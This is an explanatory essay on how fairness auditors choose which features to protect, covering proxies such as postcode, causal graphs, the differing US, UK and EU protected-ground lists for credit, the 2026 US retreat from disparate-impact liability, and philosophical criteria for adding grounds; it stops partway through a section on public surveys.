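# Choosing which features to protect in a fairness audit

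## What it means to protect a feature

A fairness audit tests whether the decisions of an automated system depend on people's features, such as sex, race or age, or whether people who differ in these features get different results. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and some American courts use them to help set bail.

Fairness auditors look for forms of algorithmic bias, which Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, defines as unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal performance or outcomes based on "racial, gender, or other attributes" of a person or group. "Other attributes" is broad enough to include income, but lenders routinely treat people differently by income, and that alone doesn't prompt an audit. So someone has to decide which attributes count before testing begins, and that choice can determine whether the system passes.

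A feature is one recorded piece of information about a person, such as income, postcode or years in the present job. A classifier is a rule that takes a person's features and returns one of a fixed set of answers, such as "grant" or "refuse". Someone can write the rule by hand, but many classifiers come from machine learning, in which software works out the rule from past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Often the rule first computes a score, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and grants the loan if the score reaches a cut-off.

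### Two meanings of "protected"

A feature is protected if an audit treats it in either of two ways. The audit may require that the decision not depend on the feature, so that changing only the applicant's race in a loan file does not change the decision. Or it may require the auditor to compare results across the groups that the feature defines, such as the shares of Black and white applicants who get a loan, and to look into any gap.

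The two tests can give different results for the same system. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, COMPAS does not use race, so changing a defendant's race would not change the score. But in 2016 ProPublica journalists found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

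Comparing groups also means choosing which result to compare. Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score were equally likely to reoffend, which is a kind of equality too, and computer scientists later proved that a tool cannot in general have both kinds when the groups reoffend at different rates. The simplest comparison ignores mistakes and looks only at acceptance rates:

gap = (share of group A accepted) − (share of group B accepted)

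The gap between two groups' acceptance rates is easy to compute and explain, but a gap of zero is weak evidence of good treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a 2022 survey of fairness measures, includes the objection that a firm could choose carefully among applicants from one group, pick at random from the other, and still accept the same share of each.

Two concepts in discrimination law roughly match the two tests. One is direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. Under the UK statute, *Equality Act 2010, Section 13* (2010), the victim need not identify a real person who was treated better. It is enough that the decision-maker would have treated other people better. For example, a bank might refuse a woman a loan that it would have given to a man with the same file. The nearest US term is disparate treatment.

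Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The EU's race equality directive uses the phrase "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" for such a rule (Better Regulation, *Article 2 Concept of discrimination*, 2000). For example, an employer might require a school diploma for a job that does not need one, when fewer members of one ethnic group hold the diploma. The nearest US term is disparate impact.

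The match with the two tests is only rough. A gap in acceptance rates is not necessarily indirect discrimination, because the organisation may be able to justify the rule that produces it. A system with no column for race in its data may still be open to a claim of direct discrimination.

### Why deleting the column does not settle the matter

The "must not depend" test has a standard form, fairness through unawareness: two people who differ only in protected features must get the same decision. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, write it as a condition on a classifier κ. For any two people x and y,

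if x and y have the same unprotected features, then κ(x) = κ(y).

The obvious way to meet the condition is to delete the protected column. A rule that doesn't use race as an input gives the same answer to any two people who differ only in race.

Deleting race from the data may achieve little if postcode correlates with it. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for loans in a segregated town, where 90 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants live in the north and the rest live in the south. The lender has deleted the race column, and its classifier approves everyone with a northern postcode and nobody else. The classifier satisfies fairness through unawareness, but it approves 90% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black ones.

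The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same mechanism as the invented example. A lender's algorithm has no racial labels but learns that postcode predicts repayment, and its results may be much the same as if it had used race. Postcode is then a proxy for race, meaning an unprotected feature that can stand in for a protected one. In the invented town, an auditor who guesses race from neighbourhood is right for 170 of 200 people, but that accuracy does not measure how far postcode changes the decision.

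Deleting postcode as well could remove information the lender has a fair claim to, since postcode is also correlated with wealth and income. There may also be no single column to delete. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One visit is far too weak a clue to tell anyone's sex, but the many weak clues in a browsing history can together identify it with high accuracy. If a developer removes the sex column that a classifier had been using, the retrained classifier will tend to use the same information spread over the other columns, and may be essentially equivalent to the old one. For similar reasons, *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, treats removing every possible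 proxy as usually not viable, because nobody can anticipate all the combinations.

Deleting the group column can narrow the gap between groups without necessarily making the classifier less accurate, as Höltgen and Oliver (2025) show in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*. Part of the reason is that a cut-off can magnify small differences between groups. In an extreme case, 55% of group A and 45% of group B repay their loans, and the classifier's only input is each applicant's group. It gives everyone in A a score of 55% and everyone in B a score of 45%, and both scores are correct on average. With a cut-off at 50%, the bank lends to all of A and none of B, so a ten-point difference in repayment rates becomes a hundred-point difference in lending rates. Without the group column, everyone would get the same score and the same decision.

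In this toy case, deletion reduces accuracy somewhat because the group was the only information the classifier had. Real datasets contain other features, and across several of them Höltgen and Oliver found that classifiers without the protected column were almost as accurate and had smaller gaps. They found a similar result for a model that assigned unemployed people to job training in a European country. They advise that anyone who wants to keep a feature such as gender in a model should have a clear justification. That seems right, but they do not offer deletion as a simple solution, and the invented town shows why an auditor should not accept it as one.

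### Causal graphs

Some decisions about what to protect depend on why features such as postcode and race are correlated, which the correlation alone does not show. The usual tool for recording the reason is a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a cause of the second.

Suppose an employer's classifier decides whom to interview, and the auditor wants to protect religion. A small graph for this case might have four arrows:

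- from country of birth to religion
- from country of birth to first language
- from first language to the score on a written test
- from the test score to the interview decision

A descendant of a variable is any variable reached from it by following the arrows forwards. Every other variable in this graph is a descendant of country of birth, and religion has no descendants. The test score is a mediator between first language and the decision because it lies on the path from one to the other. Country of birth is a common cause of religion and first language.

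Because of that common cause, religion and first language are correlated, and someone who knew an applicant's first language could guess their religion better than chance. First language is therefore a possible proxy for religion, but it is not a descendant of religion, since religion has no influence on it in this graph. The auditor could not learn this from the correlation alone, which could look the same whether religion shaped language, language shaped religion, or country of birth shaped both. If nobody had recorded country of birth, the auditor would have to know from another source that it belonged in the graph.

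### Three sets of features that can differ

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, defines a protected attribute as one on which the law forbids a decision to discriminate. An auditor who adopts that definition protects exactly the characteristics covered by the applicable discrimination law. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), who work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, write from the perspective of people who build decision-making systems. They put identifying protected groups first among ten points they consider still open.

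The auditor has to choose a protected set, meaning all the features that the audit will treat as protected. This is difficult because the features on the legal list, the features they influence, and the features the model relies on may only partly overlap. For example, sex may influence dozens of features that a given model never uses, and a model may rely heavily on postcode while using nothing on the legal list.

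An example from Cooper and Bousdira shows that a feature can be logically connected to sex without seeming to belong with it. Suppose the legal list includes sex, and the data also have columns for "on maternity leave" and "in employment". Maternity leave seems to belong with sex, since only women take it and a rule against people on maternity leave is therefore a rule against some women and no men. Employment does not seem to belong, since some men and some women have jobs and others don't. But employment is logically tied to maternity leave, because a person can only be on leave from a job. If the auditor protected every feature that such rules connect to sex, employment would be protected through its link to maternity leave, and a lender could no longer consider whether an applicant has a job.

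Cooper and Bousdira regard that as too strong and use a causal graph instead. An arrow runs from sex to maternity leave, and another would naturally run from employment to maternity leave. Maternity leave is then a descendant of sex but employment is not, so a rule that extends protection to descendants would add maternity leave but not employment.

This depends on the graph having no arrow from sex to employment. Cooper and Bousdira assume that gender does not constrain employment, which is true in the logical sense that every combination of sex and employment is possible. It is much less certain that sex has no causal effect on employment. If some employers pass over women they expect to have children, or if mothers give up work more often than fathers do, then sex influences employment, the graph needs that arrow, and employment becomes a descendant of sex.

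The choice of protected features can change the verdict on even a simple rule. In another example, an organisation offers a free training course to anyone who is neither in employment nor on maternity leave. If the auditor protects only sex, the rule passes fairness through unawareness because it doesn't use sex. If the auditor also protects maternity leave, the rule still passes, provided the auditor excludes impossible cases. Of two people without jobs, the rule would refuse one who was on maternity leave, but nobody without a job is on maternity leave. With that case excluded, the rule amounts to "offer the course to people without jobs". If the auditor protects employment as well, the rule fails because the decision depends entirely on whether someone has a job.

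Comparing results across groups gives yet another answer. Nobody on maternity leave gets the course, but some people not on leave do. An auditor who protects maternity leave in this sense will find a gap, even though going on leave doesn't change the decision for anyone who has a job.

Some auditors can look up whether maternity leave is protected. Regoli and colleagues point to the UK's Equality Act, which lists pregnancy and maternity separately from sex. An auditor whose list includes sex but not maternity has to work out whether sex covers maternity leave. Even a complete list would not show what a particular model relies on, though. A lender's model might have no column for maternity leave and still give lower scores to applicants whose salary payments dropped for nine months and then recovered.

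The auditor makes these decisions in a rough order. The auditor first reads the list of legally protected features for the country and type of decision, and decides whether to protect any others. The auditor then draws the causal graph and decides which descendants of the protected features to protect as well and which to accept as legitimate grounds for a decision. Next, the auditor decides which proxies to treat as if they were the protected feature itself. Finally, the auditor tests what the model relies on, and revisits the protected set if the test turns up a feature nobody had considered.

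## Reading the protected list off the law

The legal list contains the characteristics on which the applicable discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. A country can have several lists. Its law may forbid religious discrimination by employers but not by shops, and a statute that covers mortgages may not cover credit cards. So the auditor has to know which country's or state's law applies, what sector the organisation works in, and what kind of decision the system makes.

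Suppose a lender uses one model to score personal loan applicants in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The inputs and cut-off are the same everywhere, but the features protected by law differ.

### One credit model, three lists

In the United States the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which at first covered only sex and marital status. A White House memo in the Ford Library (1976) describes the bill that extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the use of consumer credit rights. The U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* subchapter still lists the same grounds. These credit rights include those under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as LexBlog explains, so a lender may not refuse someone for disputing an error in a credit report.

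The law sometimes allows limited use of a feature on the protected list. The U.S. Code (2011) lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A model may give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old because of age, but it may not give a 70-year-old fewer points for that reason. An auditor who only tested whether the score changes with age would fail models that the statute allows.

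The protected list depends on the product too. If the lender used the same model for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act would also apply. Its list (Federal Register, 2026) adds disability and familial status, which roughly means having children at home.

Section 4 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine protected characteristics, but copying all nine into the audit of a loan model would be a mistake. The part of the Act on services, which covers lending, leaves out marriage and civil partnership. The Act also lets financial firms treat customers differently by age, provided that any risk assessment uses relevant information from a source it is reasonable to rely on. The other seven characteristics apply to the loan model without these limits. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Protected characteristics* (2021) lists the same nine for England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland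 has its own legislation.

EU law sets out its protected grounds in several directives, which each member state has to write into its own legislation. Regoli and colleagues describe four. For jobs, these cover sex, race and ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, including loans, they cover only sex and race or ethnic origin, so those directives alone would not stop a lender's model from using religion or disability.

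A separate directive on consumer credit fills much of this gap. Regoli and colleagues quote Article 6 of the 2021 proposal, which forbids lending conditions that discriminate by nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU adopted the directive in 2023 with that rule and a proviso that lenders may offer different conditions where objective criteria justify them. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, so an older summary of EU law may give a much shorter list of protected features for credit.

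| Ground | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Ethnic or national origin | national origin | yes, as part of race | ethnic origin |
| Nationality | no | yes, as part of race | yes |
| Sex | yes | yes | yes |
| Religion | yes | yes, with other beliefs | yes, with other beliefs |
| Age | yes, with an exception for sound scoring systems | yes, with an exception for financial services | yes |
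| Marital status | yes | on the general list, but not for services | no |
| Disability | home loans only | yes | yes |
| Familial status | home loans only | no | no |
| Sexual orientation | no | yes | yes |
| Gender reassignment | no | yes | no |
| Pregnancy and maternity | no | yes | no |
| Income from public assistance | yes | no | no |
| Use of consumer credit rights | yes | no | no |
| Social origin, property, birth | no | no | yes |
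| Language, genetic features, political opinion, national minority | no | no | yes |
| Place of residence | no | no | yes |

A "no" means only that the list does not name the ground. Another listed ground may still cover it. Under EU law, for instance, treating someone worse because of pregnancy is sex discrimination.

Income from public assistance, the use of credit rights and familial status appear only on the US list. Only the UK list has separate grounds for gender reassignment and for pregnancy and maternity. Only the EU list includes place of residence and the grounds in the two table rows from social origin to national minority.

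These differences can change whether the model passes the audit. Suppose two applicants each have 1,500 a month, one from wages and the other from state benefits, and the model gives the second a lower score because of where the money comes from. In the United States, receiving state benefits is a protected ground, although the statute lets the lender ask how long the payments will probably continue. The UK list doesn't name it, so the auditor would have to find out whether, say, disabled people receive the benefit more often than others. In the EU, someone could argue that "property" or "social origin" covers it, but this is much less certain than the protection in the United States.

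### Closed and open lists

ECOA, the Equality Act and the four equality directives have closed lists. A claim has to fit one of the named grounds, so the auditor can copy the list without adding to it. The auditor still has to decide what each ground covers and how to divide people into groups.

The choice of age groups can change an audit's result. Under the Equality Act, an age group can be a single age or a range. Regoli and colleagues point out that a broad range can hide a disadvantage to a narrower one. Suppose a model approves 40% of applicants aged 20 to 25, 80% of those aged 26 to 29, and 60% of those over 60, and the two younger groups are the same size. An auditor who compares everyone aged 20 to 29 with everyone over 60 finds no gap, because the approval rate is 60% in both groups. The 20-point gap between applicants aged 20 to 25 and those over 60 appears only if the auditor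 looks at the younger group separately.

Article 21 of the Charter forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, so the named grounds are examples. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also covers many countries outside the EU, has similar wording and ends its list with "other status". Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, quotes the Convention's court as looking for a difference in treatment based on "an identifiable characteristic". Taken literally, that could include renting a home or owning an old phone.

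No auditor can test for every characteristic that a court might one day accept. A workable approach is to protect the grounds named in the law, check which others the courts have already accepted, and note any other group that the model treats differently, such as tenants, for a lawyer to review.

It isn't clear how far this openness extends to consumer credit, because Article 6 of the proposal refers to any ground "as referred to in Article 21", which could mean the named grounds or everything that Article 21 might cover. The named grounds also include property, and a lender can hardly ignore what an applicant owns. The proviso about objective criteria presumably allows for this, so requiring that the decision not depend on property at all would make little sense. The auditor could instead compare results for people with more and less property, and ask the lender to justify the difference.

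### Who has to obey the list

A European text can list a protected ground without binding the lender. The Charter applies to EU bodies, and to member states when they implement EU law. Regoli and colleagues note that it is not directly addressed to the private sector. The EU's Court of Justice has made exceptions. In *Egenberger* (2018), it let a job applicant rely on Article 21 against a private employer, in an area that EU law already covered. The Convention binds states, and *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes its effect on private actors as only potential and indirect.

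Directives normally apply to a private lender through national legislation, so the auditor of a bank in Lyon should start from French law and use the directives and the Charter to interpret it.

National law may also protect features that none of the equality directives covers. One example is socio-economic status, which roughly means a person's wealth, income, occupation and social background. Roy and Papadopoulos, using a 2019 comparison of national laws, count ten of the 27 member states that protect some version of it, and Germany is not among them. France protects economic vulnerability, Belgium protects wealth and social origin, and Hungary protects financial status and part-time employment.

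So a credit model that lowers the scores of part-time workers may discriminate on a ground named in Hungarian law. In Germany, the auditor would have to treat the same rule as possible indirect discrimination against women, if more women than men work part-time. The 2019 count is only a starting point, because countries may have changed their laws since then and a national ground may not apply to lending.

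Leaving socio-economic status off the list can hide a large difference. Roy and Papadopoulos trained a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000, using the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. They constrained the classifier to give men and women similar results within each occupation. It predicted a high income for 28% of men and 24% of women, so an audit by sex would find only a small gap.

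They then divided people by capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, as a stand-in for wealth. Among women, the classifier predicted a high income for 86% of those in the top 5% by capital gains and 22% of the rest. Among men, the figures were 90% and 24%. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because the classifier was predicting income and people with large capital gains tend to have high incomes. But an auditor who worked only from the equality directives would have had no reason to measure the gap. Whether to add this ground to the protected list when the law doesn't require it is a separate decision.

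### The US retreat from disparate impact

For decades Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, included an "effects test" that prohibited disparate impact in lending, even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. Under that test, the lender that approved only northern postcodes in the segregated town might have had to justify using postcode.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the test in a final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. On its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page, the agency takes the position that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, records that the CFPB expected some consumers to have weaker legal protection or more difficulty getting credit.

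The rule leaves every ground on ECOA's list, so a lending decision still must not depend on race. But the federal credit rule that also gave lenders a reason to compare approval rates across races is gone. An auditor who tests only for compliance with the revised Regulation B could pass the postcode lender, unless there were signs that it had chosen postcode to exclude Black applicants.

The rule makes the "must not depend" test stricter in one respect. Lenders can set up special purpose credit programmes for groups that have had trouble getting loans, and some of these programmes made race or sex a condition of entry. The CFPB now forbids lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex in that way, so auditors can no longer exempt such programmes from the test on those four features.

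The CFPB's rule is part of a wider policy. An executive order of April 2025, the Federal Register's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order by itself took nothing off any statute's list. Other agencies then acted on the areas they oversee:

- **Federally funded programmes.** In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions in its rules under Title VI, the law on race discrimination by recipients of federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Race stays on the list, but those rules no longer give the auditor a reason to compare results by race.
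- **Housing.** In January 2026 the housing department proposed to drop its own disparate-impact rules. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows such claims, so a mortgage audit should still compare groups.
- **Hiring.** In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concludes that the employment statute reaches only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that the opinion does not change the statute or end private lawsuits. An employer's auditor still has to compare groups.
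- **Consumer protection.** In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported. It will still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA, so the grounds on the auditor's list stay the same.

The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* gives the main argument for the retreat. Almost any policy affects some groups differently, so a firm that fears a lawsuit over those differences will protect itself by balancing its decisions by race, which is itself discrimination. The FTC adds that the business necessity defence often gives firms little protection in practice.

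In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states defended disparate-impact law in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They stress that the law applies only to unjustified gaps, and argue that looking at effects can uncover well-disguised discrimination and unconscious prejudice.

The FTC is right that an auditor who compares enough groups will nearly always find a gap somewhere, so a gap alone is not enough to fail a model. But the attorneys general have the stronger argument about machine learning. A model can learn to use postcode from old loan records without anyone intending it, and its developers may never notice. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would miss many of the cases that fairness audits exist to find.

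The guidance creates no new obligations and adds no protected ground to the auditor's list, but it warns firms in those fourteen states that their attorneys general still regard disparate-impact law as enforceable. The FTC's statement does not override state law, but the executive order told the US Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, so this could change. For now, an auditor in Massachusetts should check what state law requires before leaving out the comparison of approval rates. For other states, the auditor has to look up each state's statutes.

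The federal position on credit could also change, because fair-lending groups and two companies sued over the CFPB's rule in May 2026. According to the blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. In the blog's view, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB in the end, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October.

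Both cases were undecided in December 2026, so a US lender would be unwise to stop comparing groups. The comparison takes little work once the data exist. The FTC says it can still investigate whether a neutral policy conceals an intent to discriminate, and a gap as wide as the postcode lender's would give it an obvious reason to do so.

### Laws that prescribe the audit

Discrimination law forbids certain treatment and mostly leaves organisations to work out how to check for it. A few laws prescribe the check itself, including the groups to compare. The best known is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023. It covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions, so it doesn't apply to the credit model. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary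 of the results.

For each group the auditor calculates

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) ÷ (selection rate of the most selected group)

If the tool selects 40% of white men, the highest rate of any group, and 24% of Black women, the impact ratio for Black women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so 0.6 is not a failing result.

The groups are men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories from a federal reporting form, and the combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations are useful because, as Regoli and colleagues explain, a system can have equal effects on men and women, and on Black and white people, and still treat Black women very differently from white men.

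Local Law 144 doesn't require audits to cover age, disability, religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy, although the city's general human rights law forbids employers to discriminate on any of these grounds. An auditor who does only what Local Law 144 requires therefore covers only part of the legal list for hiring. Local Law 144 also requires only a comparison of groups, not a test of whether the result depends on race or sex.

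Few employers seem to have published audit reports. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 of them. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

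Colorado nearly had a much broader law, the 2024 AI Act. It would have required companies to carry out impact assessments and take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in lending, hiring and other important decisions. The Act's definition of such discrimination named grounds that few other lists include, such as limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status.

None of this took effect. Colorado postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing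 Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it sets requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights where an automated tool materially influences a decision. An auditor of the credit model in Colorado may therefore have better records to work from, but can no longer take the list of groups from the 2024 Act and has to go back to ECOA and the state's general discrimination law.

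## Deciding whether to protect more than the law requires

The legal list is a minimum, and an auditor may add features to it. The auditor of the credit model could compare approval rates for tenants and homeowners, or for people with different accents if the lender takes applications by phone. But every model treats many groups differently, so the auditor needs a reason to protect people with a regional accent and not, say, people who own a dog.

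### What makes a feature worth protecting

It seems unfair to refuse people a loan for something they cannot help, such as their ethnicity. This reason does not clearly cover religion, because people can convert. Canadian courts may add "analogous grounds" to those named in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and they count a feature as immutable if a person could change it only with unacceptable harm to their identity. In *Corbiere* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada used this test to protect members of First Nations who could not vote in band elections because they lived off their reserves. In *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015), the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan similarly argues that a feature qualifies only if it is effectively immutable or reflects a fundamental choice, meaning one that people should be free to make without penalty, such as following a religion.

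Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, use talent to show why immutability is a difficult criterion to apply. Nobody chooses how musical to be, yet music schools select for musical talent. They add that choice comes in degrees. Holding a belief is central to a person's identity, while wearing a headscarf to work is less central, and European courts have weighed wearing one against an employer's wish for a neutral workplace.

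In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen focuses instead on whether a group is socially salient, meaning that people's beliefs about who belongs to it shape how they deal with each other in many areas of life. Race and sex meet this condition, and eye colour does not. An employer who turned away everyone with green eyes would treat them badly, but they would not be treated the same way at the bank, at school or by the police. Salience is part of Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, but an auditor can also use it as a reason to protect a feature. Genes are a hard case for this approach. Carriers of a gene variant that raises disease risk are not a salient group, since often even they don't know they carry it, but an insurer could still charge them more, and the EU Charter names genetic features as a protected ground.

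Khaitan also requires relative disadvantage, meaning that at least one of the groups a feature defines must be much more likely than another to suffer lasting, widespread and substantial disadvantage. The condition applies to the feature and not to each group, so sex qualifies because women are disadvantaged, and men can then complain of sex discrimination too. Disadvantage also matters to an auditor because old prejudice may have shaped the records a model learns from. The condition is harder to apply to groups whose disadvantage is recent or disputed. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention obese people, asylum seekers and people with little education. An auditor who waited until such a group's disadvantage was long established and undisputed would add the group only after years of harm.

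The criteria give different answers for different features:

| Feature | Immutable or a fundamental choice | Socially salient | Relative disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | yes | yes | disputed |
| Income | partly | yes | yes |
| Accent | largely | yes | for some accents |
| Dog ownership | no | no | no |

Accent is the strongest candidate to add to the protected set. Few adults can lose their accent, listeners react to accents almost everywhere, and some accents put speakers at a disadvantage. The law usually covers accent only through protections for ethnic or national origin, which may not help someone from the majority population who has a working-class accent.

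Most legal lists include age, although its link to disadvantage is mixed. Older applicants can struggle to find work, but everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so unequal treatment by age can even out over a lifetime, unlike unequal treatment by race.

Income meets two of the three criteria and arguably part of the third, since many poor people cannot simply decide to earn more. But a lender has to consider income, so an auditor who adds it to the protected features should only compare groups, as with property.

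Dog owners fail every test for protection, but an applicant might still wonder why a lender considers dog ownership. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) lists relevance and merit as another consideration behind protected grounds. Relevance varies with the decision. Owning a dog may matter to a landlord but has no obvious bearing on a loan. Relevance is therefore a poor basis for a general list of protected features, though a model's use of a seemingly irrelevant feature is a good reason to question that model.

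### Groups that algorithms create

Machine learning often sorts people by features that nobody would have thought to protect. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that some Dutch car insurers charged more to customers whose house number included a letter, such as 4A. They suggest that an online shop might charge extra to users of one web browser after finding that they look less closely at prices.

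Some pricing schemes have hurt people who were already worse off. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes an American online shop that charged more in the countryside, where customers had few other shops to go to. Rural Americans are poorer on average, so poorer customers tended to pay more. Another site showed Apple users more expensive hotels, although there is no evidence that they paid more for the same room.

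If users of a certain browser or rural customers turn out to be mostly of one ethnicity, the auditor can treat the feature as a proxy. A group with no such link is harder to deal with. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that studies people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. The company finds that 5% of them disappeared owing an average of €1,000, so it now demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the group and €100 from other customers. The group has the same mix of sexes, ages and ethnicities as the country. The rule may still be unfair, because the group may be poor, the criteria look irrelevant to the people they affect, and 95% of them will never miss a payment.

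Wachter divides such groups into two kinds. Some, like dog owners or video gamers, are easy to understand but unprotected. Others are defined by data that no human can interpret, such as mouse movements or the pixels in a picture. In Wachter's view, both kinds usually fail the traditional criteria for protection, and the EU's Court of Justice has long resisted adding new grounds. Wachter still argues that the law should protect them.

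The argument starts from the value of clear criteria. A student who knows that a university selects on grades can study harder. People whom a model groups by their mouse movements can't adapt in this way, because they don't know that the group exists or how to leave it, and the next version of the model may define the group differently. Membership therefore works like an immutable characteristic, even though it isn't fixed. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and gives five sources for it: opacity; vagueness; instability; involuntariness and invisibility; and the lack of any social concept of the group.

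This harm is real, but an auditor can't turn it into a list of features to protect, because nobody can name the groups in advance. Almost any input to an opaque model could also count as artificially immutable, including inputs that are good evidence of whether someone will repay. The harm comes from how the model decides, so requiring the lender to disclose its criteria and keep them stable seems more direct. Wachter's own standards for a good criterion, which are stability, transparency, empirical coherence, and ethical and normative acceptability, support this approach. An auditor can apply them to whatever the model relies on without first declaring browser users a protected group.

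### Closed, open and mixed lists

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide whether courts may add to a list of protected grounds. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare three designs.

With a closed list of protected features, companies know in advance what the law forbids, and the list carries a legislature's authority. But it goes out of date, and it deals badly with someone who suffers discrimination as a lesbian Muslim, for example, because a court has to fit the case under sexual orientation or religion. Companies can also avoid the list by using neutral-looking substitutes for the features on it. Even the bodies that enforce a closed system may interpret it loosely. Dutch equality law had no public health exception when the national blood bank excluded sexually active gay men as donors because of the risk of HIV. The Equal Treatment Commission decided that the exclusion concerned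 sexual behaviour and was therefore only indirect discrimination, which the government was allowed to justify.

A fully open rule, such as "everyone is equal before the law", covers distinctions based on house number or web browser as well as those based on race. But companies cannot tell which distinctions they will have to defend, and judges have more room to apply their own biases. Courts may also have to hear trivial complaints, such as one about slightly different taxes on different types of car.

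The mixed design names some grounds and lets courts add others that resemble them, as the European Convention on Human Rights does. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer it for algorithmic decisions. They would combine it with an open set of justifications, since nobody could list every good reason for a model to treat people differently in advance. This design has a drawback too, because people may assume that a ground missing from the list matters less.

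The mixed design also suits an auditor. The auditor starts with the features named in law and adds another only after writing down which of them it resembles and why. Accent, for example, resembles ethnic origin closely enough to be added. A gap on an added feature should lead to a request for justification rather than an automatic fail, because the organisation had no legal notice that the feature would count.

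### How people and researchers have chosen

An auditor could also ask the public which features a model should not use. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports online surveys of 576 people, run in autumn 2017, about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Participants rated how fair it was for a bail decision to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS takes into account, including current charges, school grades and the criminal records of friends and family. In a pilot, participants also picked their reasons from eight properties, such as whether the information was relevant, reliable, private or under the defendant's control.

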